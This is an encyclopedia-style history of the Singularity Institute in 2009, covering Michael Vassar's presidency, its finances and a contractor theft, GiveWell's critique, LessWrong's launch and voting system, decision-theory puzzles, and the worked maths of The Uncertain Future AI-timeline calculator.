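# The Singularity Institute in 2009: LessWrong's Launch and the New York Summit

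## The institute in early 2009 and Michael Vassar's presidency

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI) was a small American charity that worked on the dangers of AI more capable than humans. Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded it in July 2000, and since 2013 it has been called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). "Singularity" is a loose term for a future break in history that greater-than-human intelligence would cause. In 2009 Michael Vassar became SIAI's president, and the institute helped start the discussion site LessWrong, held the Singularity Summit, its annual conference, in New York for the first time, and put a forecasting tool on the web.

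Its founders had first meant to build such an AI themselves. When Yudkowsky (2001) announced that SIAI had become a tax-exempt charity, he gave its long-term purpose as implementing the Singularity directly, through a "seed AI" that could understand and improve itself. That July the institute began work on Flare, a programming language for this purpose, which it cancelled in 2003. During those years Yudkowsky came to think that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality, and the danger of building AI wrongly became his main subject.

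The institute's official mission changed more slowly. Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a wiki chronology, collects the mission statements from the institute's tax forms. Until 2006 the mission was to create a "Friendly, self-improving" AI. From 2007 to 2009 it was still to develop a safe, self-modifying general AI, along with a community of researchers. In 2010 the wording shifted to the theory of safe AI and humanity's chances of surviving its own technology. So when Vassar arrived, SIAI's official aim was still to build AI, though its staff mostly wrote, made forecasts, recruited people and ran a conference.

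The British mathematician I. J. Good had described the idea behind the worry in 1965, calling it an "intelligence explosion". Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that outdid people at all intellectual work could design a better machine than they could, and that machine could design a better one still. Progress would accelerate only if each gain in ability more than made up for the growing difficulty of further improvements. If it did, the step from roughly human ability to something far beyond it could be short, leaving little time to correct a mistake. Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated this in late 2008 on Overcoming Bias, a blog they both wrote for. Yudkowsky thought that one AI could pull far ahead of the rest of the world in a short time, while Hanson expected slower growth spread over many systems. SIAI presented the fast scenario to the public in 2009.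 The science blogger Razib Khan heard the SIAI researcher Anna Salamon speak that October and summarized her as saying that general AI "will come fast if it comes" and will be beyond our comprehension (Khan 2009, *Singularity Summit 2009*).

Yudkowsky called the remedy Friendly AI, meaning advanced AI whose makers have given it goals that are good for humans and stay that way. Keeping the goals good is a separate problem, because a system that keeps rewriting its code might alter them. Its designers would need some assurance that the thousandth version still had the same goals as the first. On this view, progress towards general AI is harmful if progress on Friendliness lags behind it, and SIAI later gave that as a reason for keeping some of its work private.

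At the start of 2009, very few people did this work. Tyler Emerson had been executive director since March 2004. Under him, SIAI moved to the San Francisco Bay Area, started the Summit and won the support of PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel, who matched $100,000 in donations in the winter of 2005–06. Yudkowsky was a research fellow. Ben Goertzel held the title of director of research, but for SIAI he worked only on OpenCog, an open-source attempt at general AI. The money came from a handful of donors. Brandon Reinhart, a LessWrong reader with no tie to the institute, examined its tax filings in *SIAI – An Examination* (2011) and found that three men had given a total of $323,000 in 2007: Thiel ($125,000), Robert Zahra ($123,000) and Brian Cartmell ($75,000). In 2008 SIAI ran the only deficit in its filings for the decade, apparently because it spent its surplus from 2007.

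### Vassar's plan

Emerson left in early 2009. On 16 February, Vassar told supporters in *Introducing Myself* that he had been taking over the management for a few weeks, and that volunteers, donors and aspiring researchers should now write to him. He gave no reason for the change. Vassar had supported SIAI informally since its founding and had helped arrange matching funds for its 2007 fundraising drive. He had a degree in biochemistry and an MBA, had served with the Peace Corps in Kazakhstan, and came from SirGroovy.com, an online music-licensing company he had founded. He worried about nanotechnology as well as AI, and had written with Robert Freitas on the risks of molecular manufacturing.

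His statement also set out a plan of work. The Summit came first in the plan, as a success to build on, and he held it in New York on 3 and 4 October. Forbes' *The Transhumanists* (2009) put the audience at more than 800 and the price of a weekend ticket at $498.

He also wanted SIAI's staff and outside scholars to do more research and publish it. He cited as a model Yudkowsky's two chapters in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a 2008 Oxford volume. Several conference papers followed. Reinhart lists two at a European conference on computing and philosophy in July 2009, one on how to forecast AI and one by Carl Shulman on arms control and intelligence explosions. Shulman co-wrote two more for the Asia-Pacific counterpart in October, both on machine ethics. Peter de Blanc wrote a mathematical paper on expected utility, and Salamon gave an invited talk on long-term AI forecasting at the Santa Fe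 Institute. This was a respectable year for an organisation of its size, but Shulman wrote or co-wrote three of the four conference papers, and AI researchers generally did not read papers from philosophy conferences.

The forecasting tool was further along than anything else in the plan. Salamon, Steve Rayhawk, Thomas McCabe, Rolf Nelson and others had written software that combined a person's judgements about separate developments and showed where they were inconsistent. Vassar reported in February that the content and algorithms were complete and only the interface remained to be finished. The site, The Uncertain Future, went online around October, and SIAI announced the beta version on 12 December.

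Another item was a survey of experts, academic and otherwise, on when advanced AI might arrive and how dangerous it would be. Vassar thought later studies might look at the biases that affect people's views of AI. Reinhart's list of 2009 papers and talks includes no such survey, so SIAI had not presented one by the end of the year, though it may have started one.

Finally, Vassar promised to look "vigorously" for outside scholars whose work SIAI could support with grants. His example was Shane Legg, who had already won an academic prize from SIAI's Canadian branch for *Machine Super-Intelligence* and would co-found the AI company DeepMind in 2010. There is no record of SIAI finding another such scholar in 2009. It found new people that year by inviting them to live with the group.

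After Emerson left, the institute put less weight on OpenCog, its most direct involvement in building a general AI. This shift was not in the plan. Goertzel stepped down as director of research in 2010, and Timelines connects the two events.

### The house in Santa Clara

SIAI ran its first summer intern programme in 2008. In the summer of 2009 it brought 15 LessWrong readers to a large house in Santa Clara, in the Bay Area, to work on projects meant to reduce existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. One of them, a software developer from Sweden, had worried beforehand that he would not be talented enough. He used his vacation to spend five weeks there, working on the Summit's website and The Uncertain Future and writing papers with Shulman and Nick Tarleton.

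That worry was common enough for SIAI to address it when it made the programme permanent. In *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows*, posted in December, Salamon (2009) invited people to come on a rolling basis instead of for a fixed summer term. SIAI would cover room, board and, where necessary, airfare, but pay no stipend. Applicants only had to send a short email. Salamon told those who hesitated to apply that "That kind of timidity destroys the world, by failing to save it." She argued that an extra application takes almost no time to read, while a capable person who never applies is a serious loss.

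Fellows could research decision theory (how an agent should choose) or anthropic inference (how to reason from the fact that one exists to observe anything), or write academic papers on questions such as how fast an AI takeoff would be. They could also edit and publicise The Uncertain Future, improve the LessWrong wiki, or help plan a popular book. Salamon asked for ability, a serious aspiration to rationality and a passion for reducing existential risk. Her long list of other welcome qualities included management experience, legal training and any difference from the typical LessWrong reader. She also invited applicants to "consider long term life paths", so the fellowship was as much a recruiting programme as a source of labour. It had some success in recruiting. De Blanc, a Visiting Fellow in 2009, was a research fellow by early 2011, and Luke Muehlhauser, who came as an unpaid visitor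 in 2011, was running the institute by the end of that year.

The call also started an argument about whom SIAI should attract and how. One reader asked why it recruited from an amateur website instead of from Google, Intel or IBM. Others thought good technical papers would attract the rare people it needed better than popular writing could. Yudkowsky answered that writing up his mathematics for publication was a lower priority than his book on rationality. Wei Dai, known for an early design for digital money, replied that most potential donors were not experts in AI or decision theory and had little besides status to judge SIAI by. SIAI's later dealings with GiveWell supported Dai's point.

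### Money and a theft

SIAI's tax filing for 2009 shows $432,139 in gifts and $194,686 from the conference. Gross receipts were $631,794, which the institute later reported to Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Yudkowsky received $95,550 and Vassar $52,083. Their combined pay was about 23% of receipts and a somewhat larger share of spending, since SIAI spent less than it took in. Yudkowsky's figure overstates his normal annual pay because the payroll company had booked a month of his 2010 salary in 2009. Reinhart judged 2009 cheaper and more productive than 2008, and noted that officers' pay had been falling while the programmes grew.

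The same filing reports that a contractor misappropriated $118,803. Amy Willey, an intern who had started in September, discovered the theft in November 2009. SIAI made her chief compliance officer in December and chief operating officer the following April. In 2012 SIAI said instead that two former employees had taken the money. By then it had won judgments against both for the full amount and had recovered several thousand dollars.

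The sum was nearly a fifth of the year's receipts and more than twice Vassar's pay. SIAI still had net assets of about $170,000 at the start of 2010. ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, a page of data from the institute's tax filings, implies this figure by listing net assets of $439,831 at the end of 2010 after a surplus of $270,229. Donors do not seem to have been put off, since revenue rose to $914,898 in 2010.

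Readers of Reinhart's analysis were less forgiving. One called it embarrassing that an organisation devoted to existential risk had failed to guard against such an ordinary risk, and another saw one failure of internal controls as evidence of more to come. Someone familiar with the board's work replied that its members could now check the bank accounts online at any time and reviewed the transactions every month. The organisation was turning over $600,000 a year and these checks were new, which supports the critics, at least about its management before the theft.

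### GiveWell's doubts

GiveWell looks for charities where a donation does the most good, and several of its followers had asked about SIAI. GiveWell responded in June 2010 with *Singularity Summit* (2010), in which Holden Karnofsky wrote that AI carried enormous risks and benefits and that it was a shame so many people laughed the subject off. He did not think SIAI was a strong opportunity for donors.

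Karnofsky explained why in the comments. Supporters often argued that if the whole future is at stake, even a minute reduction in the risk outweighs anything an ordinary charity can do. He compared this with "Pascal's Mugging", a thought experiment in which a stranger promises an astronomical reward for a small payment, and the size of the reward seems to make paying rational however unlikely the story is. He was troubled by cases where he had no sense of the probability except that it seemed very low. If he trusted the number, he would pay to avert even a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths. It also bothered him that the arguments for existential-risk charities would sound equally good whatever the facts about the particular people and proposals.

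Nick Beckstead replied that one can be unsure of a probability and still be confident that it exceeds some floor. If an effort has a one-in-ten-million chance of lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point, the expected reduction is one in a billion, and Beckstead thought a lifetime of well-aimed donations could plausibly achieve that. The odds of casting the deciding vote in an American presidential election are also around one in ten million in some swing states, and few people call voting there a Pascal's mugging. But Beckstead admitted that he could not show the one-in-a-billion figure to be right, and Karnofsky answered that he could not comfortably put SIAI's chance of success above any floor.

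Karnofsky interviewed SIAI's staff in February 2011. He now granted the main premises, that an AI without the right goals could destroy humanity and that a Friendly one built first would be immensely good, but he doubted the team. He said that if SIAI's people had rare insight, they ought to be able to produce something outsiders could recognise, such as patents, commercially viable inventions or publications outside philosophy. The staff named Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, as impressive supporters. Tallinn had spent several days in the Bay Area looking for a good rebuttal of SIAI's ideas and found none. This was a fair answer to doubts about the ideas, but it had little bearing on whether SIAI could carry them out. The staff also said that they had changed course often, citing Flare as an example, and that publishing methods useful for general AI could help someone else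 build a dangerous one. Karnofsky suggested harmless fields such as speech recognition and translation, but the staff disagreed. Neither side wanted to rest the case on Pascal's Mugging, and SIAI said it had no immediate plans for more money. In January 2012 Karnofsky still held his 2010 view.

The staff had told him that they were testing themselves partly by trying to publish in traditional academic journals. By December 2011 the institute's position had changed. In *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director*, Muehlhauser argued that journals meant delays of four months to two years and many hours of polishing, while more people read blog posts anyway. He also estimated that SIAI had 30 to 40 papers "just waiting to be written" because it lacked people to write them.

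Shulman had reached a similar conclusion when he reviewed a set of papers for which SIAI had sought donations in 2010. He wrote that there had been a "substantial planning fallacy" about how easily skilled people could make progress on them, through the Visiting Fellows programme or otherwise. Several papers did appear, most of them late. An outside author never delivered the paper on philanthropy and AI risk, and a second writer had not finished it either. The plan of February 2009 had relied on finding capable people and giving them time and support, but finding them proved easier than getting finished papers from them.

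Vassar's interests were by then moving beyond AI. In early 2011 he was working on a "Persistent Problems Group", a panel of experts that would make sense of the confused research literature on subjects such as nutrition. He still signed the Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* as president that year. In November the board appointed Muehlhauser executive director, and Vassar, at his own suggestion, gave up his salary to start a personalised medicine company. He kept the title of president for a time, then left in 2012 to found the company, MetaMed. ProPublica lists him as an unpaid director in the institute's filing for 2014.

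## The launch of LessWrong

Yudkowsky had been writing on Overcoming Bias almost every day since August 2007, and by late 2008 neither he nor Hanson wanted to keep up the pace. In *Whither OB?*, posted on 17 November, Yudkowsky (2008) told readers that Hanson would soon cut back and that he himself was far behind schedule on other work. The blog was getting over 250,000 page views a month. He thought they could recruit about seven authors to each write one post a week, open the site to its readers, or close it and leave the archive online.

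Kai Chang, who was not a regular editor, had written the most popular post on Overcoming Bias so far, about a professor who slipped one false statement into every lecture. Yudkowsky guessed that other readers had stories as good. He and Hanson had no time to vet them all, but readers could vote on submissions and the editors could pick the best for a front page. He proposed starting a community site alongside Overcoming Bias, which would continue with fewer posts.

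Several people who replied disliked the idea of voting because they thought it had led to groupthink and lowest-common-denominator content on Digg, Reddit and Slashdot. One reader made an exception for Hacker News, a programmers' forum whose members had recently voted to ban election stories, and concluded that people vote better on rules than on individual comments. Another suggested adapting Reddit's code, which had become open source. The new site used that code, including its voting system.

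Yudkowsky also had a longer-standing reason for wanting a community. According to Deku-shrub's *History of Less Wrong*, he had spent the early 2000s on a mailing list called SL4, frustrated that people there could not reason in ways he found obvious. He tried and failed to teach them Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence. He then worked on AI safety directly, made less progress than he wanted, and decided that he first had to teach the thinking skills the research needed. On 7 February 2009 he told readers of Overcoming Bias that he was protecting a future that kept everything people value, and that he meant to reach it through Friendly AI. Whoever built such an AI would have to understand rationality well enough to construct it in a machine, and would also need plenty of ordinary human rationality.

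Two days later, Yudkowsky (2009) explained in *And Say No More of It* how the new site fitted into his plans. He had tried for years to launch a movement directly around the Singularity, but it "just wasn't getting traction". In his view, rationality had wider appeal and gave supporters something to do, such as handing out flyers, holding events or getting schools to teach the psychology of bias, whereas Friendly AI research offered outsiders very little. He therefore planned to produce rationalists first and then try to recruit some of them. He thought this required pursuing rationality for its own sake and accepting that many of the site's members would never join his cause.

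One reader objected that nobody can fully serve two aims at once, since every concession to the hidden aim takes something away from the open one. Yudkowsky replied that the objection assumed perfect reasoners. Imperfect reasoners can do worse at a goal by pursuing it directly, and a rationality site that kept steering its visitors towards SIAI would soon have had fewer visitors. The conflict remained, however, because Yudkowsky still had to decide how much recruiting the site could do without driving visitors away.

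### From beta to open posting

LessWrong's beta went live in late February 2009, and ordinary users could write posts from early March. Writers have dated the launch to both times and to 1 February. The 1 February date is wrong, because Yudkowsky wrote on 9 February that the developers were still working on the site.

Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of the rationality community* dates the registration of LessWrong's domain to 10 December 2008. On 27 January 2009, Yudkowsky thought one or two weeks of work remained. GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading LessWrong's posts, dates "About Less Wrong" to 23 February and a thread for bug reports to 26 February. Yudkowsky (2009) announced the beta on Overcoming Bias in *Tell Your Rationalist Origin Story… at Less Wrong* on the evening of 26 February in America, which was already 27 February in universal time. Visitors could register and comment,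 but only administrators could post. He opened posting on 5 March. The EA Forum dates the founding to early March, which fits the opening to contributors, while LessWrong dates it to February.

In January, Yudkowsky planned for Overcoming Bias to serve as LessWrong's front page and show the posts that the editors had promoted. By the time of the beta he, Hanson and Nick Bostrom, who directed the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, had revised the plan. In the end each site listed the other's five latest posts in its sidebar. Readers of *Posting now enabled on Less Wrong* (2009), Yudkowsky's notice on the old blog, asked why there had to be two sites. Hanson wrote two of the first posts on LessWrong, but Overcoming Bias became his personal blog. Yudkowsky moved his own old posts to LessWrong as seed content and had the old addresses redirected there. This gave newcomers hundreds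 of essays to start with, which were later arranged into reading lists called the Sequences.

SIAI did not officially run LessWrong. A later version of the site's About page describes it as brought to readers by FHI and hosted by the software company Trike Apps. FHI and SIAI had both offered money for software in November 2008. SIAI influenced the site mostly through people. Yudkowsky was on SIAI's payroll, Salamon, Rayhawk and Shulman wrote some of the early posts, and that summer SIAI filled its house in Santa Clara with LessWrong readers.

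### Votes and karma

Any registered user could comment, and each reply appeared under the comment it answered. Users voted posts and comments up or down, and a person's karma was the sum of the votes they received. On 5 March, Yudkowsky (2009) announced in *Posting now enabled* that users needed 20 karma to publish a post. An administrator could also grant someone temporary permission to post. Editors promoted the posts they thought best to the front page. Yudkowsky left the choice of topics mostly to the voters, but asked them to demand more of a post the further its topic was from rationality, and to be wary of "rational" arguments for political views they already held.

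The software automatically upvoted every comment on its author's behalf and counted that vote towards the author's karma. A user could therefore reach the 20-karma threshold by posting 20 comments, even if nobody else ever voted on them. Yudkowsky knew about the bug and treated it as a low priority. The developers fixed it that spring.

The surviving About page is from a later period and includes several rules that were not in place at launch. By then, a vote on a main post moved its author's karma by ten points instead of one. LessWrong had also added a discussion area, where posting required only 2 karma. The site limited users' downvotes to four times their karma and collapsed comments with a score of −3 or lower. The tenfold weighting made a first post risky, because a newcomer with exactly 20 karma whose post fell to −3 lost 30 points and the right to post again.

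On the day posting opened, Kaj Sotala, a regular commenter, said he had felt drawn to upvote a comment he found unremarkable because it already had a high score. Another user, Johnicholas, soon wrote about this problem, which economists call an information cascade. If people look at the existing ratings before giving their own, later votes mostly repeat earlier ones and add little information about the comment. In response, a reader named Marcello built a browser extension that hid authors' names and vote counts.

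### Two months without the Singularity

From its launch until the end of April 2009, LessWrong banned users from discussing its founder's main subject, the Singularity and artificial general intelligence. According to LessWrong, users took to calling these "The Topics that Must Not be Named" and SIAI "The Institute that Must Not be Named".

Yudkowsky had announced the ban in his post of 9 February. He had filled Overcoming Bias with posts about the Singularity for months, and he apologised to readers who had no interest in it. He also feared that a site for a general audience would narrow to one topic before it had found that audience. He worried most about the effect of Friendly AI on the people who cared about it. Someone had to write such an AI before anyone could run it, and writing it required a theory. The theory required theorists, who needed funding, and funding depended on public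 support, which somebody might have to build by handing out flyers. People fixed on running the AI found the early steps dull. Yudkowsky had seen people become less keen on work like handing out flyers for rationality when they thought it might also help Friendly AI, even though this gave them a second reason to do it.

He offered no evidence for this beyond his own experience, and some readers had come for the subject he was banning. One of them begged him to bring it back. Another reader thought the Singularity movement had too much traction already. Yudkowsky answered that other people's versions of the "Singularity" had taken over the public's idea of it, and that SIAI might have to change its name one day, as it later did.

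Users enforced the ban. When one listed his disagreements with Yudkowsky about AI, another told him to leave such topics until May. Salamon suggested a sister site for AI, running on the same code, so that the rationality community could stay separate after the ban ended. Nobody created the sister site at the time, and the ban seems to have lapsed on schedule without any announcement. By August, members were writing about how an AI should make decisions, and in December SIAI used the site to advertise for Visiting Fellows.

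Much later, a reader commented under the February post that LessWrong needed to be separate from SIAI, because refining human rationality was a superb mission in its own right. Another suggested inviting other causes to recruit there too, and wondered why none had come when Yudkowsky had repeatedly said they would be welcome. He had imagined Friendly AI as one cause among several on the site, but in practice it was the only one.

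### Early readers and their complaints

LessWrong quickly attracted posts and comments. Yudkowsky (2009), in *Progress Report*, counted 12,428 comments on 113 articles, an average of about 110 each. Users had written 100 of the articles since 5 March. He later edited the report, and a reader who commented on the edited version dated the original a month earlier, so the figures could come from any time between March and late April. They evidently exclude the old essays. The busiest thread, with 314 comments, asked people what they believed that most others on the site did not. Yudkowsky said the pace of posting exceeded his "fondest hopes", and concluded that having to go through an editor had put off far more people than he had realised.

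He also wrote that the first comment a visitor saw under a post would be "something highly intelligent". A user named Marshall called this sales talk and said the first comment was just as likely to be "runaway conformity". He thought users were showing off their logic on matters of little practical use and had no patience with anyone who did not fit Yudkowsky's idea of a rationalist. Another reader found that members rewarded applause lines and punished criticism more than he expected rationalists to.

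Marshall had deleted his account. He complained that Yudkowsky had earlier asked everyone to vote him down for vagueness and told him he was not ready to comment. Yudkowsky now guessed that Marshall had been "karma farming", posting many comments for the automatic point and then deleting them. Marshall denied it and asked why a grown man would want to collect points. He had left hundreds of comments, but nobody could judge their quality because the text was gone.

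The most careful defence of the voting came from a commenter who said that any reasonably intelligent group treats agreement and disagreement in a predictable way. Well-argued agreement gets many upvotes, and well-argued disagreement gets upvotes and a long discussion. Poorly argued agreement gets a few upvotes or none, while poorly argued disagreement gets voted down "viciously". According to the commenter, people who complain of groupthink have usually argued badly and resent that equally bad arguments on the popular side go unpunished. That may well describe some of the complainers, but it also supports a good part of their complaint. If sloppy dissenters lose karma, sloppy supporters do not, and posting requires karma, then over time more of the site's posts will come from supporters.

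Yudkowsky wanted to test separate buttons for agreement and quality once he had more programmers. One reader doubted that people could tell the two apart, citing one of his own downvotes, which he had attributed to bad reasoning but might have cast because he disagreed. LessWrong introduced separate agreement votes across the site in 2022. Yudkowsky was less apologetic about moderation, arguing in *Well-Kept Gardens Die By Pacifism* (2009) that good online communities mostly die because they refuse to defend themselves. In his account, a fool arrives, the quality of discussion drops, and the better members enjoy it less and leave.

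A survey from that spring gives some independent evidence of how uniform the members were. Scott Alexander, who wrote as Yvain and was one of the most popular early contributors, ran it and published the answers of 166 people in May. *Survey Results* (Alexander, 2009) reported that 160 of the respondents were men, their median age was 25, and 148 of the 158 who stated their race were white. More than four in five were atheists. They differed more in politics. Of those who gave a usable answer, 45% were libertarians and 38% were liberals. On the Singularity, 85 people preferred Yudkowsky's version and 29 preferred Hanson's. The respondents' median guess for its date was 2067, while the mean was 9899 because one person had answered 100,000.

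Respondents who had been in the community longer and had read more of the old essays were more likely to accept two unusual ideas that Overcoming Bias had promoted: the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics and cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them. Alexander thought the essays had persuaded them, but conformity or the departure of sceptics would produce the same pattern. He had run a couple of hundred correlations and warned that some would look significant by chance. Only three respondents had actually signed up for cryonics.

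### The counterfactual mugging

Some of the site's most original work was on decision theory. During the ban, a reader asked whether it covered puzzles about "Omega", an imaginary being that predicts people's choices perfectly and never lies. Apparently it did not, since Vladimir Nesov, an early member of the site, posted a new Omega puzzle, *Counterfactual Mugging*, on 19 March.

Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid the $100 on tails. Omega now comes to you, explains all this, and tells you that the coin has landed tails. Do you pay? (Unlike in Pascal's Mugging, the odds here are even.)

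Before the toss, the answer is easy. A person with a policy of paying can expect

½ × (−$100) + ½ × $10,000 = $4,950,

while a person with a policy of refusing can expect nothing. Anyone who heard about the game in advance would gladly sign a contract to pay. After the toss, paying costs $100 and brings in nothing, because the coin has already landed and the $10,000 is out of reach for good.

This makes the puzzle harder than the better-known Newcomb's problem, in which Omega offers you an open box containing $1,000 and a closed box. Omega has put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it predicted that you would take only that one. People who take only the closed box can defend their choice by pointing to the money they received. Someone who pays Nesov's $100 can say only that they would have been rich if the coin had landed the other way.

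The puzzle mattered to people who worried about self-modifying AI. A machine that expected such offers and could rewrite itself would turn itself into one that pays. If its decision theory still recommended refusing, it would have reason to abandon that theory. In July Yudkowsky discussed a version with larger sums in a post on problems he could not solve. He was sure that paying was right but had no general theory that gave that answer.

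Wei Dai supplied one on 13 August, in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. An ordinary agent first rules out every possible world that conflicts with what it sees, then picks the best action for the worlds that remain. Once it has ruled out heads, it has no reason to pay. Dai's agent skips the first step. It treats itself as a program that turns inputs into outputs, and for each input it chooses the output with the best results across all the worlds it started with, weighted by their original probabilities. In Nesov's game the input is "the coin landed tails and Omega wants $100". In the tails world the program actually receives this input. In the heads world Omega makes its prediction by working out what the program would do with the same input. The output must be the same in both worlds, so "pay" means −$100 in one and +$10,000 in the other. The average is again $4,950, and the agent pays.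 It can still learn from experience in the ordinary sense, because it can give different outputs for different inputs. Dai's approach became known as updateless decision theory.

Yudkowsky's own proposal, *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, followed on 19 August. He held that an agent should choose as though it were settling the output of the computation it carries out, wherever that computation runs, including inside a predictor. This solves Newcomb's problem, where Omega's past prediction and your present choice are both results of the same computation. It does not by itself make the agent pay Nesov's $100, because the agent still updates on the coin and gives the heads world no weight once it knows the coin landed tails. Dai's theory also uses the idea of one computation running in several places, but it solved Nesov's problem because its agent does not update.

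A critic can ask why anybody should refuse to update, and so give up real money for the sake of a world they know did not happen. Dai's theory has no independent argument for doing so, because it starts from the weights that the agent gave to the two worlds before the toss and keeps them. Dai also relied on what he called the agent's "mathematical intuition" to work out what would follow from each possible output, and left open how a machine could have one. Opinion on LessWrong was divided. In Alexander's survey, a few months before these posts, 53 of the 124 people who answered the question would have paid Omega and 71 would not.

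### Later course

The site grew for several years. Deku-shrub puts its peak in 2011–13, at more than 15,000 page views a day, compared with roughly 8,000 for Overcoming Bias in late 2008. Around 2013 many core members stopped posting. SIAI, by then called MIRI, had enough supporters for Yudkowsky to concentrate on AI research. Others were busy with the growing community in the Bay Area, or with their own blogs, where they did not have to ask whether a subject suited LessWrong. Activity reached its low point in 2016–17, but the readership had scattered more than it had shrunk. *This LessWrong Survey had the lowest turnout since Scott's original survey*, a post on the site, lists 3,083 responses for 2016, compared with 1,090 in 2011.

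A team led by Oliver Habryka then rebuilt the site. They imported the old database and opened a public beta at a different address that September, as *LW 2.0 Open Beta starts 9/20* (2017) announced. Veteran users were to vote on whether it should take over the original address. In the discussion of the vote under *Leaving beta*, an organiser of the San Francisco meetup asked the team to get the new event listings working first, because lesswrong.com was still the meetup's main source of newcomers. The old site closed in March 2018. That year the team also opened the Alignment Forum, a companion site for technical AI safety research that shares its posts with LessWrong. GreaterWrong's archive runs to 2025. The article *Eliezer Yudkowsky* on Kris Yotam's wiki, a March 2026 copy of Wikipedia's, still introduces LessWrong with its 2009 motto, as a community blog for "refining the art of human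 rationality".

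## The Uncertain Future, a calculator for AI timelines

In his survey, Alexander had asked LessWrong's readers for a single date for the Singularity. Users of SIAI's forecasting tool, The Uncertain Future, instead answered nine questions, including how long computers would keep getting cheaper and how likely a nuclear war was. The site then calculated what their answers implied about the arrival of human-level AI. SIAI defined human-level AI as a machine roughly as competent as a person at solving problems, making plans and achieving goals in the real world, whether or not it was conscious or had a sense of humour.

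SIAI built most of *The Uncertain Future* in the summer of 2008. The notes to its source code list Rayhawk, Salamon, McCabe, Nelson, Michael Anissimov, Bryan Bishop and Michael Blume as developers. The first five also wrote the paper on forecasting AI for the July 2009 philosophy conference near Barcelona. SIAI announced the tool publicly in December 2009.

### The case against a single story

In *Changing the Frame of AI Futurism*, Rayhawk, Salamon and colleagues (2009) complained that the best-known futurists each described one future. In 2005, for instance, the inventor Ray Kurzweil had published a range of dates for AI without attaching probabilities to them. A story can be plausible at every step and still be unlikely. If it has five independent steps, each with an 80% chance, the whole story comes true only about one time in three. But the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman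 had shown in 1983 that people often judge a specific scenario more probable than a vaguer one that includes it. Rayhawk and colleagues expected experts to make the same mistake about AI, and policymakers to neglect whatever the favoured scenario left out.

They thought extending past trends was not a safe alternative, because conditions could change over several decades and break the trend. They proposed dividing the question into parts and asking for a probability distribution on each, a curve that spreads a person's belief over the possible answers. Many users then found that they had given less than half of their total probability to the future they had thought most likely.

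The division also let someone who knew about computers but not nuclear war enter their own figures on computers and accept the experts' figures on war. Two people who disagreed about AI could compare their answers and might find that the disagreement came from their views on neuroscience.

An obvious objection is that nobody has data on events that have never happened. In The Uncertain Future's *Frequently Asked Questions*, SIAI replied that people use such probabilities whether or not they state them. A person crossing the road looks out for cars and not for falling anvils, even without data on how often anvils fall. SIAI treated a probability as the odds at which someone would bet, and cited "Dutch book" theorems, which show that a person whose odds break the rules of probability can be led into a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. The betting argument is a good reason to make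 one's beliefs consistent, but consistent beliefs can still be badly wrong.

### Simulating a brain

The tool divided human-level AI into two kinds. Neuromorphic AI would be a software model of the human brain, detailed enough to reproduce its intelligence. Programmers would copy features of the brain without having to understand how the whole brain worked. Non-neuromorphic AI covered everything else, and SIAI expected its designers to work from a theory of intelligence.

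For neuromorphic AI, as SIAI explained in *A5 Math*, one of the site's help pages, the model multiplies three probabilities:

P(neuromorphic AI by year T) = P(AI is possible) × P(enough hardware by T) × P(enough brain knowledge by T)

The first question does not depend on the year. Buttons beside it loaded SIAI's interpretation of well-known opinions, such as 5% for the philosopher John Searle, who held that no program is sufficient for thinking, and 90% for the physicist Stephen Hawking.

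The hardware probability depends on how much computing a brain simulation needs, how much money the best-funded project has, and how much computing a dollar buys. The project has enough hardware when

computing per dollar > computing needed ÷ money available

The user does not know the computing needed or the money available, but the model treats both as constant from 2010 to 2070. A project therefore cannot attract a bigger budget by showing good early results. Computing per dollar, by contrast, grows exponentially, following Moore's law, and then levels off towards a ceiling at roughly the date the user chooses. Moving that date by a few years changes the ceiling a lot, because computing per dollar keeps doubling until then.

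Most of the curves are lognormal, which means the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve. Lognormal curves suit quantities that people can estimate only to within some factor. The site's example figures for the computing power needed to simulate a brain ranged from 10¹⁴ operations a second to about 2 × 10¹⁹, depending on how much detail the simulation had to copy. A lognormal curve also arises when many independent factors multiply together, and SIAI thought technological uncertainty often had this form.

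A lognormal quantity cannot be negative, so a curve for dates needs a year zero. SIAI chose 1950, roughly when serious work on AI began. If μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the logarithm of the number of years since 1950, the probability density for year t is

f(t) = 1 / (σ√(2π) (t − 1950)) × exp(−(ln(t − 1950) − μ)² / (2σ²))

If the median is 2040 and σ is 0.3, the median falls 90 years after 1950, and one standard deviation multiplies or divides those 90 years by about 1.35. The curve therefore puts a probability of about two-thirds on the years between 2017 and 2071, and it extends further after the median than before it.

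### An example for 2030

Suppose a user wants the probability of neuromorphic AI by 2030. All the inputs in this example are invented. The user thinks there is a 90% chance that AI is possible. Their median estimate of the computing needed is 10¹⁷ operations a second, with a standard deviation of 1.5 powers of ten. Their median estimate of the money available is $10⁹, with a standard deviation of 0.5 powers of ten. For simplicity, a dollar in 2030 buys exactly 10¹⁰ operations a second, though the real model would use a distribution for this figure too.

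Dividing the computing needed by the money gives a median threshold of 10⁸ operations a second per dollar. The two uncertainties combine to a standard deviation of √(1.5² + 0.5²), or about 1.58 powers of ten. A dollar buys a hundred times the median threshold, which is two powers of ten, or 1.26 standard deviations, above it. About 90% of a bell curve lies below that point, so the probability of enough hardware is 0.90.

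For brain knowledge, the user enters the curve with a median of 2040 and a σ of 0.3. The year 2030 is 80 years after 1950, and (ln 80 − ln 90) ÷ 0.3 is about −0.39. About 35% of a bell curve lies below that. The result is

0.9 × 0.90 × 0.35 ≈ 0.28

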